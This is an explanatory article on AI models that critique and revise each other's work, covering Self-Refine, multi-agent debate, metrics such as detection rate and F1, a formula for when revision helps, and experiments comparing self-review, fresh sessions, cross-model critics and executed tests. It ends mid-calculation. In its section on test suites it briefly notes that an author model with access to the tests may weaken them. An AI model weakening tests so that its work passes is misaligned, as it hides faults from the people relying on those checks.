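# AI models that critique and revise each other's work: how the loops are run, and whether they scale better than human review

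## What a critique-and-revision loop is, and what it would mean for it to scale

In a critique-and-revision loop, one AI model produces a piece of work, a critic comments on it, and the work goes back for revision until a stopping rule is met. The models are large language models, which generate text or computer code in response to written requests. Software teams run these loops on code, and researchers have tried them on data analyses and scientific hypotheses. Much of the interest comes from a shortage of reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though a vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey. A second model that checked work as well as a person does would remove that bottleneck. Whether any model does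 so depends on how the loop is run and how "as well as a person" is defined.

### A loop from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the last `n` entries of a log. The model writes one line of Python, `return entries[-n:]`, where the minus sign means "count from the end". When `n` is 3, the function correctly returns the last three entries.

A second model receives the request and the function, with instructions to look for faults. It reports that when `n` is 0, the function returns the entire log instead of nothing, because Python reads −0 as 0 and starts at the beginning. The first model changes the line to `return entries[len(entries)-n:]`, which calculates the starting position from the length of the log. This fixes the case of 0 but creates a new fault when someone asks for more entries than the log contains. If they ask for five entries from a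 log of three, the starting position is −2, and the function returns two entries where the original correctly returned all three. The second model reads the new version and reports this too. The first model changes the line to `return entries[max(0, len(entries)-n):]`, which keeps the starting position from going below 0. The second model finds nothing more to report, and the loop stops.

The story is invented, but Python does behave this way. A critic reads the revision as well as the draft because repairs can cause new faults.

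The model that wrote the function is the author model, and the one that looked for faults is the critic. The reviser is whoever changes the work, usually the author model, though it could be a third model or a person. A round is a critique followed by a revision, so the log function went through two rounds and a last critique that led to no change. The critic may be the author model in the same conversation (self-review), the same model in a new conversation (fresh-session review) or a different model (cross-model review).

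The stopping rule in the example, "stop when the critic reports no fault", depends entirely on the critic's opinion. A programmer could instead have written a test suite, a set of small programs that run the function with `n` at 0, 3 and 5 and compare the results with known answers. That would be an external check, a test of the work that does not depend on a model's opinion, and the first version would have failed it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, distinguish a design that ends on a judgment of quality from one that continues until a verifier, such as a test suite, passes. They use the word "loop" only for the design with the verifier, though most writers use it for both.

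### Origins

Two papers of 2023 gave the loop its current form. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write, criticise and rewrite. In one of their examples the model adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time; its own feedback objects that this is slow and supplies the formula N(N+1)/2; the rewritten code uses the formula. They asked the model for feedback that pointed to a particular passage and proposed a particular action. With separate letters for the author model *A* and the critic *C* (in Self-Refine they are the same model), the procedure for a request *x* is

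$$y_0 = A(x), \qquad f_t = C(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = A(x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

Here *y₀* is the first draft and *fₜ* is the feedback on draft *yₜ*. After each piece of feedback, a program applies the stopping rule, which may depend on the content of the feedback or only on the number of rounds. The list in the last formula is long because the author model is given every earlier draft and criticism, which is meant to keep it from repeating a mistake.

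Two months later Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed a more symmetrical arrangement called multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer the same question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and updates its own, for one or more rounds, so every copy is both author and critic.

The version with two fixed roles soon became a standard design. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it "evaluator-optimizer". By 2026 developers were selling components for these loops. In *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, OpenAI announced a plugin that lets its coding system, Codex, review work done in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding system. If the user switches on the plugin's optional gate, Codex reviews the result whenever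 Claude is about to finish, and Claude cannot finish until it has dealt with the findings. According to *Automating the Cross-Model Review Loop* (2026), a practitioner's guide, OpenAI recommends using the gate only under human supervision, because the two systems can run for a long time and use up the customer's allowance.

### Three things that look like a loop

Majority voting also uses several model calls on one question, but involves no criticism. Several copies answer separately, and a program takes the most common answer. Du and colleagues tested it as an alternative to debate. The two are easy to confuse because a debate can end in a vote. MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* describes a debate in which the models revise their answers first and a majority decides afterwards. Voting requires a program to recognize when answers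 are equal, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two correct versions of the log function may look quite different, so a vote between them is meaningless unless someone first runs both and compares what they return.

Agents (models that use tools and take several steps on their own) can divide a task without looking for faults in each other's work. For example, one agent writes the database code while another writes the web page, and a coordinator joins the pieces. A system can also combine division of labour with critique. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes splitting the critic's job among up to seven specialised reviewers, for security, performance, documentation and so on, with a coordinator that removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are.

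A critique-and-revision loop changes only the piece of work, whereas training a model on another's feedback changes the model itself. When the log function is finished, the author model is unchanged and may well write `entries[-n:]` again in a new conversation. Madaan and colleagues stress that Self-Refine needs no training. A developer can save the exchanges and train on them later, which Du suggested to MIT News as a route to self-improvement, but that is a further step with its own risks.

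### What people do in the meantime

"Human review" covers three arrangements that differ a great deal in cost and protection.

A loop may require a person to approve every change. This is the traditional rule in software, where a programmer opens a pull request (a proposed set of changes) and a colleague must accept it before it joins the main code. A model can critique the changes before the colleague reviews them, without replacing the colleague. According to its documentation, Anthropic's Code Review product posts its findings as comments on the relevant lines and neither approves nor blocks the pull request. However, people may approve changes without reading them carefully. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that customers say many pull requests are only skimmed, and Huang and Zhou describe "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests click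 "approve" by reflex.

A person may instead approve only some changes. In Huang and Zhou's version, rules first block the dangerous actions, other rules then let the low-risk ones through, and a person sees whatever remains. The sorting depends on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. Anthropic's Claude Code team works this way, using automated checks, model reviews and human approval according to risk (InfoQ, *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code*, 2026). The team aims for the least human review time that does not raise reverts (changes that it later has to undo) or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026).

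Both arrangements put a human in the loop, at least for the changes that reach a person, because those changes wait for approval. An audit doesn't, because someone reads a sample of the changes only after they have taken effect. An auditor who reads 50 changes out of 1,000 will find about one in twenty of the errors that got through, so the audit offers almost no protection. It is useful for estimating how often errors get through, but even that estimate is poor when the sample is small. If 3 of the 50 changes contain an error, the best estimate is 6%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

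### Four questions inside "scales better"

People who claim that loops scale better than human review may be claiming any of four things.

People who say a critique-and-revision loop scales may mean throughput, the amount of work checked per day. Models have an obvious advantage here. At Cloudflare, engineers typically waited hours for a first human review, while the model reviewers start when an engineer submits a change.

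People who say these loops scale better than human review may mean that each check takes less money for computation, less waiting, and less of a person's time to read the findings. In March 2026 Anthropic described a system in which a planner, an author model and a critic built a game-making application together, at more than twenty times the cost of one model working alone. That figure compares the whole system with a single model, so it doesn't show whether the critic was cheaper than a human tester, which is what a manager would want to know.

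The escape rate is the share of real errors that pass every check and end up in work that people use. It can't be inferred from speed or price.

Finally, they may mean that quality keeps rising as the loop uses more model calls, through more rounds or more critics. Researchers call this test-time scaling, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine as one method. Throughput is the number of pieces of work completed, and a loop could easily raise that without improving each piece, or the reverse. In Anthropic's web design experiments, which ran for 5 to 15 iterations, the critic's scores rose and then levelled off, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A fair test also has to give each method the same number of calls. Three models that each answer and then revise once use six calls, so they should be compared with a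 vote among six answers, not three.

### A loop that is faster, cheaper and worse

A hypothetical team's programmers and models produce 1,000 changes a week, 100 of which contain one real error each. Human reviewers have time for 200 changes, at $40 each, and the other 800 wait. A loop can process all 1,000 at $2 each. The example makes two generous assumptions, that every real error reported is fixed correctly and that no fix causes a new fault.

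| | Human review | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Changes checked | 200 | 1,000 |
| Real errors in them | 20 | 100 |
| Real errors found | 14 | 50 |
| Real errors missed | 6 | 50 |
| False alarms | 2 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 50% |
| Precision | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The loop checks five times as much work as human reviewers do, at a twentieth of the price per change, but it misses half the errors, while people miss 30%. If the team hired enough people to review all 1,000 changes, it would pay $40,000 and they would miss 30 errors. The loop would cost $2,000 and miss 50. It would save $38,000 but miss 20 more errors, so it is the better choice if a missed error costs less than $1,900 on average. The average cost is probably below that for an internal dashboard and probably above it for a payment system.

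The answer also depends on what happens to the 800 waiting changes. If the team gets impatient and merges them unread, another 80 errors escape, so 86 of the original 100 end up in use, and the mediocre loop looks very good. A fair comparison therefore has to measure the loop against the review that people actually do.

The lower rows of the table are the standard measures of a critic. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the critic finds: 50 of 100 for the loop. A false alarm is a reported fault that is not a fault. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 50 of 80. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

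$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision, stays close to the lower of the two. A useless critic that reported an error in all 1,000 changes would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

F1 is convenient for ranking critics but a poor guide to whether one can replace a human reviewer, because it gives missed errors and false alarms the same weight. For someone who wants to stop reading the changes, the detection rate matters most. Precision matters more to a developer who has to read all the comments. It also matters in an automatic loop, because an author model that acts on a false alarm may change correct code.

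All of these measures except precision need a full list of the real errors. Experimenters often create one by planting the errors themselves. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted errors in each. Software matched the critics' findings to the 150 planted errors by location and shared keywords, and credited each error at most once per review. This method gives an exact denominator but is somewhat less realistic, because a critic gets no credit for a real error that nobody planted and can lose credit for a correct finding in unexpected words. Teams at work have no such list and have to track reverts and incidents instead, which leave out every error that nobody has noticed yet.

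## Deciding what the critic checks against

If a critic flagged drafts at random, some of the revisions would repair real faults and others would damage work that was fine. A round of critique helps only if the repairs outnumber the damage, which depends on how well the critic can tell good work from bad and on how good the drafts were to begin with. To judge the work, the critic has to compare it with something, which may be as strict as a proof checker or as loose as its own impression.

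### A one-round model

A simplified model, in which every draft is either right or wrong, illustrates what one round of critique and revision does. Let *p* be the chance that the draft is right. If the draft is wrong, the critic flags it with probability *d* (the detection rate), and the reviser then repairs it with probability *r*. If the draft is right, the critic flags it anyway with probability *f* (the false-alarm rate), and the reviser then breaks it with probability *b*.

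A right draft stays right unless the critic flags it and the reviser breaks it, so it survives with probability 1 − *fb*. A wrong draft becomes right only if the critic flags it and the reviser repairs it, which has probability *dr*. After one round the chance of a right result is therefore

$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)\,dr$$

Repairs and damage cancel when (1 − *p*)*dr* equals *pfb*, which happens at

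$$p^* = \frac{dr}{dr + fb}$$

Below this level another round raises the chance of a right result, and above it another round lowers it.

For example, a critic might detect 60% of wrong drafts, of which the reviser repairs half. The critic might also flag 20% of right drafts, of which the reviser breaks half. Then *dr* is 0.3, *fb* is 0.1 and the level is 0.75. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to that level, so a draft with a 0.50 chance of being right rises to 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.70. A draft that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.84 after one round and continues falling towards 0.75.

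This critic flags wrong drafts three times as often as right ones. But an author model that is right 90% of the time produces nine right drafts for every wrong one, so *dr* has to be nine times *fb* for the loop to fix as many drafts as it spoils. With the other numbers unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to below 7%. A critic that helped one author model can therefore do harm when a more accurate model replaces it.

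If *f* is 0, the level is 1 at any detection rate above 0, provided the reviser can repair what the critic detects. In theory, even a critic that catches a tenth of the errors eventually reaches that level. This is the main attraction of an external check, because a loop that stops when the tests pass never revises a program that has passed them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula in different notation and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the repair and breakage rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. Measured accuracy stayed close to the predictions and approached the level the formula predicted without passing it. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, accuracy still ended up at the same level. But the models were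 from the GPT-4 Turbo generation or older, and the "critique" consisted of asking the question again.

The formula's most serious omission is errors that the critic can never detect. It assumes that the critic has the same independent chance *d* of catching any wrong draft in any round, but a critic that lacks the relevant knowledge will miss the same error every time. Suppose half the drafts are wrong, and the critic always detects 60% of those and never the other 40%. With no false alarms, the formula predicts that accuracy will climb to 100%, but the loop would actually stop at 80%, with the critic flagging none of the remaining errors. The formula also ignores work with several faults, rates that change from round to round, and loops that keep the best version instead of the last.

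### A critic with only its own opinion

Early experiments on self-review had conflicting results, and the formula explains much of the conflict. Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine improved results by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks such as rewriting a reply in a dialogue, where judges chose the version they preferred. On school mathematics, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models couldn't find their mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on a solution amounted to "everything looks good". With *d* that close to 0, revision can change very little. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

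A few months later, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models lost accuracy when they reviewed their own answers. GPT-3.5's score on a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review, and GPT-4's score on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two. Other researchers had published large gains on these same tests, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Using the answer key sets *f* to 0, because the loop never changes a right answer. The gap of more than 50 points between the two GPT-3.5 results gives some idea of how badly the model judged its own answers.

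Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of Self-Refine's successes. On a task that required writing a text using a long list of given words, Self-Refine had raised the share of words covered from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues rewrote the original request to state the requirement clearly. The first drafts then covered 81.8% of the words, and self-review lowered that to 75.1%. Much of the critique's apparent benefit had come from telling the author model about a requirement that the request should have made clear. Clarifying the request takes less work than adding a critic to a loop, so it is probably worth trying first.

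Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no study in which prompting a model to criticise its own answers under fair conditions reliably improved them on general tasks. Studies that seemed to show otherwise had used the correct answers somewhere in the loop or had started from needlessly weak drafts. Models could revise well when they received reliable feedback, so the bottleneck was producing that feedback. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that Olausson and colleagues had found the same problem in code. A model that repaired its own programs gained only modestly because its comments on them were poor, and human-level debugging did much better.

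Kamoi and colleagues noted some exceptions. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name on its list separately, which is easier than producing the list. Training a model specifically to give feedback also worked, though many of these methods relied on more than 100,000 training examples.

### What newer models changed

Newer evidence is more favorable to self-review. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five more recent models answer, review their answers without outside help, and revise once. Pooled across the models, accuracy or score rose significantly on every benchmark. The paper also reports how many answers changed in each direction, which lets us calculate the rates in the formula. The last three columns below are calculated from those counts.

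| Model and test | Right before | Right after | Share of wrong answers repaired (*dr*) | Share of right answers broken (*fb*) | Stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large, logic formulas | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% | 88% |
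| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions, multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 37% |

In the logic task, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. Finding them is hard, but checking a proposed answer only requires substituting the values, and models changed almost no right answers to wrong ones there. In the multiple-choice tasks in the table, the models began close to their stopping levels, so another review helped little. On hard reasoning questions, Claude Haiku corrected a fifth of the wrong answers but changed more than a third of the right ones to wrong ones, which left its overall score nearly unchanged.

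On the hard reasoning benchmark, the gains were larger for the kinds of question that two other models had rated easy to verify (rank correlation 0.65). This fits the exceptions that Kamoi and colleagues allowed. Self-review seems to work when the question itself provides a way to check the answer.

Reasoning models may already do much of this checking in the long chain of working they write before answering. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the Gemini Pro models' small gains, along with the lack of room for improvement. Over-eager revision is still a problem. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score dropped. The experiment didn't cover programming or long-form writing, the main uses people want loops for, and it didn't compare asking a model to reconsider with taking a vote among several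 answers.

*The self-critique paradox* (2025), a blog post by the data company Snorkel AI, reports that five rounds of self-critique lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 98.1% to 56.9% on visual puzzles that were easy for it. On puzzles where it had scored 0%, its score rose to 60%. Snorkel AI recommends critique for hard tasks but not for easy ones.

The test is too small to support that advice. It used 50 tasks, and only three of Claude's hard ones improved. Snorkel AI also grouped the tasks by the model's starting accuracy, so the group that started near 100% could only fall and the group that started at 0 could only rise. Claude's two groups ended almost level, at 57% and 60%, as the formula predicts for a loop with a stopping level near 58%. The groups for the other model, OpenAI's o4-mini, ended far apart, at 78% and 20%, which the formula does not predict. The closest result in the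 academic literature to the 41-point fall is the collapse of GPT-3.5 in 2023. Stav and colleagues found no fall that large in newer models, though they ran one round and Snorkel AI ran five.

### The checks, from strictest to loosest

Some checks give more trustworthy verdicts than others, but the strictest ones usually examine the least. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) call this limit the coverage principle: feedback helps only to the extent that the check producing it can detect the property that is broken.

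A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. It cannot detect that somebody has formalised the wrong theorem, which is a real difficulty in mathematics. A compiler is just as strict but checks much less. It rejects malformed programs and, in some languages, programs that confuse one type of data with another, but it accepts a well-formed program that computes the wrong thing. Python accepts all three versions of the log function from the opening example, including the two faulty ones.

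Compiler messages therefore help, but not much. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, they raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about 5 percentage points on average, mostly in languages and models with many simple compilation errors. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai (2025) gave models faulty programs with different kinds of feedback. The models repaired 49.2% with "compiler" feedback and 53.1% with minimal feedback. According to a replication, *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), the "compiler" feedback was the output of pylint, which inspects a program's text without running it, and the minimal feedback was a generic request for repair. Pylint's messages may well have drawn the models' attention away from the real fault.

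A test suite misses faults in cases that nobody thought to test, and it enforces any wrong answer written into it. A suite that tested the log function only with *n* = 3 would pass all three versions. Ordinary tests also tend to miss insecure or hard-to-maintain code, and an author model with access to the tests may weaken them.

A failed test may reveal little about the cause. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) ran loops on a laptop with small models of one to three billion parameters. Using test results raised one model's share of solved problems from 46.7% to 57.3% on a standard set of Python exercises. Nearly all the repairs were to programs that had crashed, for instance because of an undefined name. In such cases the error message identifies the problem and the line it is on. Programs that ran but returned a wrong answer mostly stayed wrong. When McAndrews removed the rule that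 stopped the loop once a program passed, *f* in the formula rose above 0: the reviser broke programs that already worked, and every further round did net harm.

Larger models make better use of a failed test. Li and Shi describe an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 mishandled a boundary case, received the input with the expected and actual results, and rewrote only the faulty block. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) used 32 problems that models often failed. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round when given error messages and failed test cases, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less. This better use of feedback may be the more important change reasoning models have brought to loops, since it makes a given external check more useful.

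Reading the tests is less reliable than running them. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (2025), critics that could read the reference tests but didn't run any code correctly predicted the build status of 82.1% of the changes. They were wrong about nearly one in five, and running the code could have shown the build status directly.

A critic can check a factual claim against a retrieved document, which is the closest thing to a test for such claims. This comparison misses errors that the document shares and bad inferences from correctly quoted facts, and it can't settle claims that no available document covers. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that web search improves corrections, but they note that several studies gave the search engine only to the critic. The author model could have used it for the first draft, so those studies don't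 show that a loop was necessary. When Li and Shi tried a loop on research reports, the first drafts already scored 0.98 for factual accuracy by their measure, which left little room for feedback to improve accuracy.

A written rubric is a list of requirements that a critic goes through one at a time, such as "every table states its units". A critic that checks only these items will miss any fault they don't mention. How far to trust the result depends on who or what judges the items. Software can count words or measure a page, but if a model does the judging, the rubric only organises the model's opinion. Judging items separately is still useful. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, note that if each of ten items in a document is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole document is right only 35% of the time. A single verdict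 of "good" on such a document would be easy to give but usually false.

The critic's own opinion ranks lowest, though in principle it covers everything. It cannot reveal what the critic doesn't know, and even a different model may share some of the author model's blind spots. Unanimous opinions can also be uninformative. Freeman and colleagues, who tested ways of getting consistent answers about industrial equipment, used the same model to write the answers and to judge them. One method won all 100 of its comparisons, but they decline to conclude that its answers were correct. Another repeated a request until the model judged two successive answers close enough, and they warn that an answer can be stable but wrong.

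A loop can make work worse if the critic has a poor view of it. Li and Shi showed a model screenshots of 15 figures, and it rated 14 of them perfect. Software that measured the position of every element found defects in 12. The model missed defects because the screenshots had cropped out whatever ran off the page. With such a model as the critic, a loop made slide layouts worse, while the measuring software led to repairs.

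### Opinion and executed tests on the same problems

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison between a critic's opinion and the results of running tests, in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. They gave difficult competition problems to one author model, Qwen2.5-Coder (an open model for programming), and changed only the feedback. The last two columns show repairs and breakages as percentages of all problems, so subtracting breakages from repairs gives the change in the total.

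| Feedback for one revision | Solved | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 7.88% | – | – |
| The model's own critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| The model's critique after reading the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Critique by a specially trained critic, without tests | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

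Opinion alone repaired almost as many programs as the raw test results did, but it lost most of that gain by breaking programs that had been right. In the formula, its stopping level is about 10%, barely above the starting point. The raw test results helped surprisingly little until the model wrote a critique based on them, which repaired more programs and broke none. *NL-Debugging* (2025) similarly found that test results improved debugging and that an added step of analysis improved it further. So the test is most valuable for deciding whether a program needs revision, and a model can then work out what the failure means.

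All the percentages are small because the problems were far too hard for this model. In the rows with test results, the model also had the advantage of seeing the problem's unit tests, which users seldom have. A programmer's own tests are normally less complete than the standard by which users eventually judge the program.

The trained critic challenges the ranking because it ran no tests when it reviewed a program, yet did as well as the critique based on test results. Xie and colleagues had trained it by rewarding critiques that led to programs which passed their tests, so test results had already shaped its judgments. *ExecuCritic* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different model. Instructing a model to act as reviewer, or running Self-Refine, did worse than a single author model trained on test results. A critic trained together with the author model did better still, beating the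 trained author model alone by an average of 3.4 points across six benchmarks.

The trained critic's results also test the formula. Given the first-round result, the formula predicts 15.0% after two rounds and 17.8% after three, but Xie and colleagues measured 14.2% and 15.2%. The shortfall grows, as one would expect if the easy errors were fixed first and the critic could not detect, or the reviser could not fix, those that remained.

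In another experiment, using Dai's benchmark, models repaired 57.9% of programs with test results, 62.9% with one type of model-written feedback (LLM-Expert) and 48.8% with another (LLM-Skilled). A mixture of feedback types did best, at 63.6%. But every program in the benchmark was faulty, so models never had to tell faulty programs from correct ones, which is the task at which model opinion does worst. The results are a fair guide to how well different kinds of feedback explain a known fault.

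Li and Shi kept the programming tasks the same and varied only the evidence available to the critic. For faults in a program's behaviour, running tests led the loop to a solution with far fewer resources than the model's critique did, while a tool like pylint, which reads the code without running it, didn't help. In their main experiment, on 15 hard tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, the full loop passed all 15, compared with 13 when they generated many separate answers and used the tests to choose the best. The same tests guided the revisions and scored the results, so whether the programs were correct beyond passing them depends on how good the tests were.

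## Choosing the critic: the same model, a fresh session or a different model

The author model in the log example may have learned that Python reads −0 as 0 but overlooked the case because the conversation had been about the last three entries. In self-review, that conversation is still there when the model checks its work. Fresh-session review removes it, so the model reads the function as it would read someone else's code. If the model never learned how Python treats −0, though, a fresh session would not help. Cross-model review uses a model with different training, which may have learned the rule or may have the same gap.

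The remaining options are to use a more skilled critic, either a stronger model than the author model or one trained for this kind of checking. Neither is necessarily more independent of the author model. A stronger critic often comes from another developer, so experiments tend to change training and skill at the same time, which makes many of them hard to interpret.

### Clearing the conversation

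Song (2026) argues for a fresh session in *Cross-Context Review*. Earlier text in a conversation can anchor a model's later judgments, and models tend to agree with the people they talk to. Song also cites Ken Tsui's work on 14 open models, which often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when given it as outside text. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%. A fresh session presents the model's own work as outside text, so it ought to help.

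Song's experiment supports this only in part. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then reviewed versions with planted errors. It reviewed each version three times in each of four ways, for a total of 360 reviews. On a scale of 0 to 100, a new session that contained only the work had an F1 of 28.6. A single self-review scored 27.1, a new session that also contained the original request scored 23.8, and a second self-review in the same conversation scored 21.7. When Song averaged the runs, only the gap between the new session with just the work and the second self-review was statistically significant.

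The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, based on the first run, in which it led single self-review by 37.2 to 25.7. In the second run self-review led by 28.6 to 25.0, and Song later excluded the third self-review run after an audit of the records. The corrected version claims only that a second look by the same model should take place in a new session. Even this comparison is still imperfect, because the fresh sessions mostly produced English reviews, while the self-reviews were in Korean. English may help the model reason, but the software that matched findings to errors used Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors found in English reviews.

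A fresh session is still a sensible default because it costs little. Song estimates that a fresh session processes about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and developers charge for), while the conversation that produced the work often has more than 50,000.

Song also tried the method on a draft of the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. A later session that focused on the references found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The earlier session had reviewed the same draft without flagging them. Both sessions started without the history of the draft, so the difference probably came from what each one checked.

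### Bringing in a different model

Song then gave the same 30 pieces, with their 150 planted errors, to critics from other developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed the pieces both with and without the original request. With the four Claude arrangements, this made ten conditions and 900 sessions. Song removed the doubtful run and 14 failed calls, which left 856 sessions.

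| Critic | Saw the request | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Claude, self-review | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8 |
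| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Claude, second self-review | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

None of these critics performed well. The best found two fifths of the planted errors, and most of what each one reported matched no planted error. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1. Its lead over a fresh Claude session was not significant, but 30 pieces of work are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two. Again, only the second self-review differed significantly from the fresh session.

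GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 8.3 points, compared with 1.5 points between a fresh session and a single self-review. This suggests that the critic's skill matters more than its independence from the author model, although even the larger gap would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It seems unwise, at least, to replace a capable model with a cheap one just to get a different critic.

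The averages combined opposite results for code and tutorials. On code, the fresh Claude session scored 40.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2 with the request and 29.8 without it. On tutorials, the fresh session scored 24.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 with the request and 40.7 without it. All six conditions with an outside model beat all four Claude conditions on tutorials. The presentation scripts showed no clear pattern. In a small follow-up on 12 fact-checked news articles, both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly above a fresh Claude session.

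Song suggests that Claude understands the patterns in its own code, while a different model brings different expectations to prose. But Claude's lead on code came from precision. GPT-5.4, when given the request, found slightly more of the planted errors in code (40.0% against 36.7%) but also reported more problems that didn't match any planted error. Some of those may have been real faults. Each category has only ten pieces, and Song didn't test the reversal between code and prose for significance, so the result is tentative and needs another experiment.

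Outside models raise one distinctive kind of false alarm. About 7% of their false alarms were claims that a feature or tool did not exist when it probably did, presumably because the critic's training data didn't cover it. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and didn't check the sorting.

The experiment comes from a single-author preprint, and all its texts are in Korean. The matching software can credit a report that points to the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Song also used only one model at each level of skill, and GPT-5.4 is from a later generation than Gemini 2.5, so the design cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one.

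Another problem probably makes same-model review look too good. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors itself, and a model that plants an error on request can usually recognize it as an error. People want a second model to catch the mistakes that the author model makes because it can't recognize them, and an experiment with planted errors largely leaves those out.

### What the second critic adds

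Two critics with the same score can still be worth using together if they find different errors. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, both without seeing the request. They had 35 in common, so together they found

$$56 + 64 - 35 = 85$$

errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The second Claude session had added only 8 errors to the first one's 56, whereas GPT-5.4 added 29. The difference between the two pairs was significant.

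This is weaker evidence for using a different model than it looks, because GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude sessions together. A better comparison for the mixed pair is two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces with no failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The gain is 4.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be due to chance.

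The results also depend on which runs are used. The three fresh Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure uses the best run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair found more errors than the best Claude pair, but the pairs are not independent because they reuse the same few runs.

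If the two critics' misses had been independent, the mixed pair should have done better than it did. Each planted error would have escaped Claude with probability 94/150 and GPT-5.4 with probability 86/150, and the expected number found by at least one of them would have been

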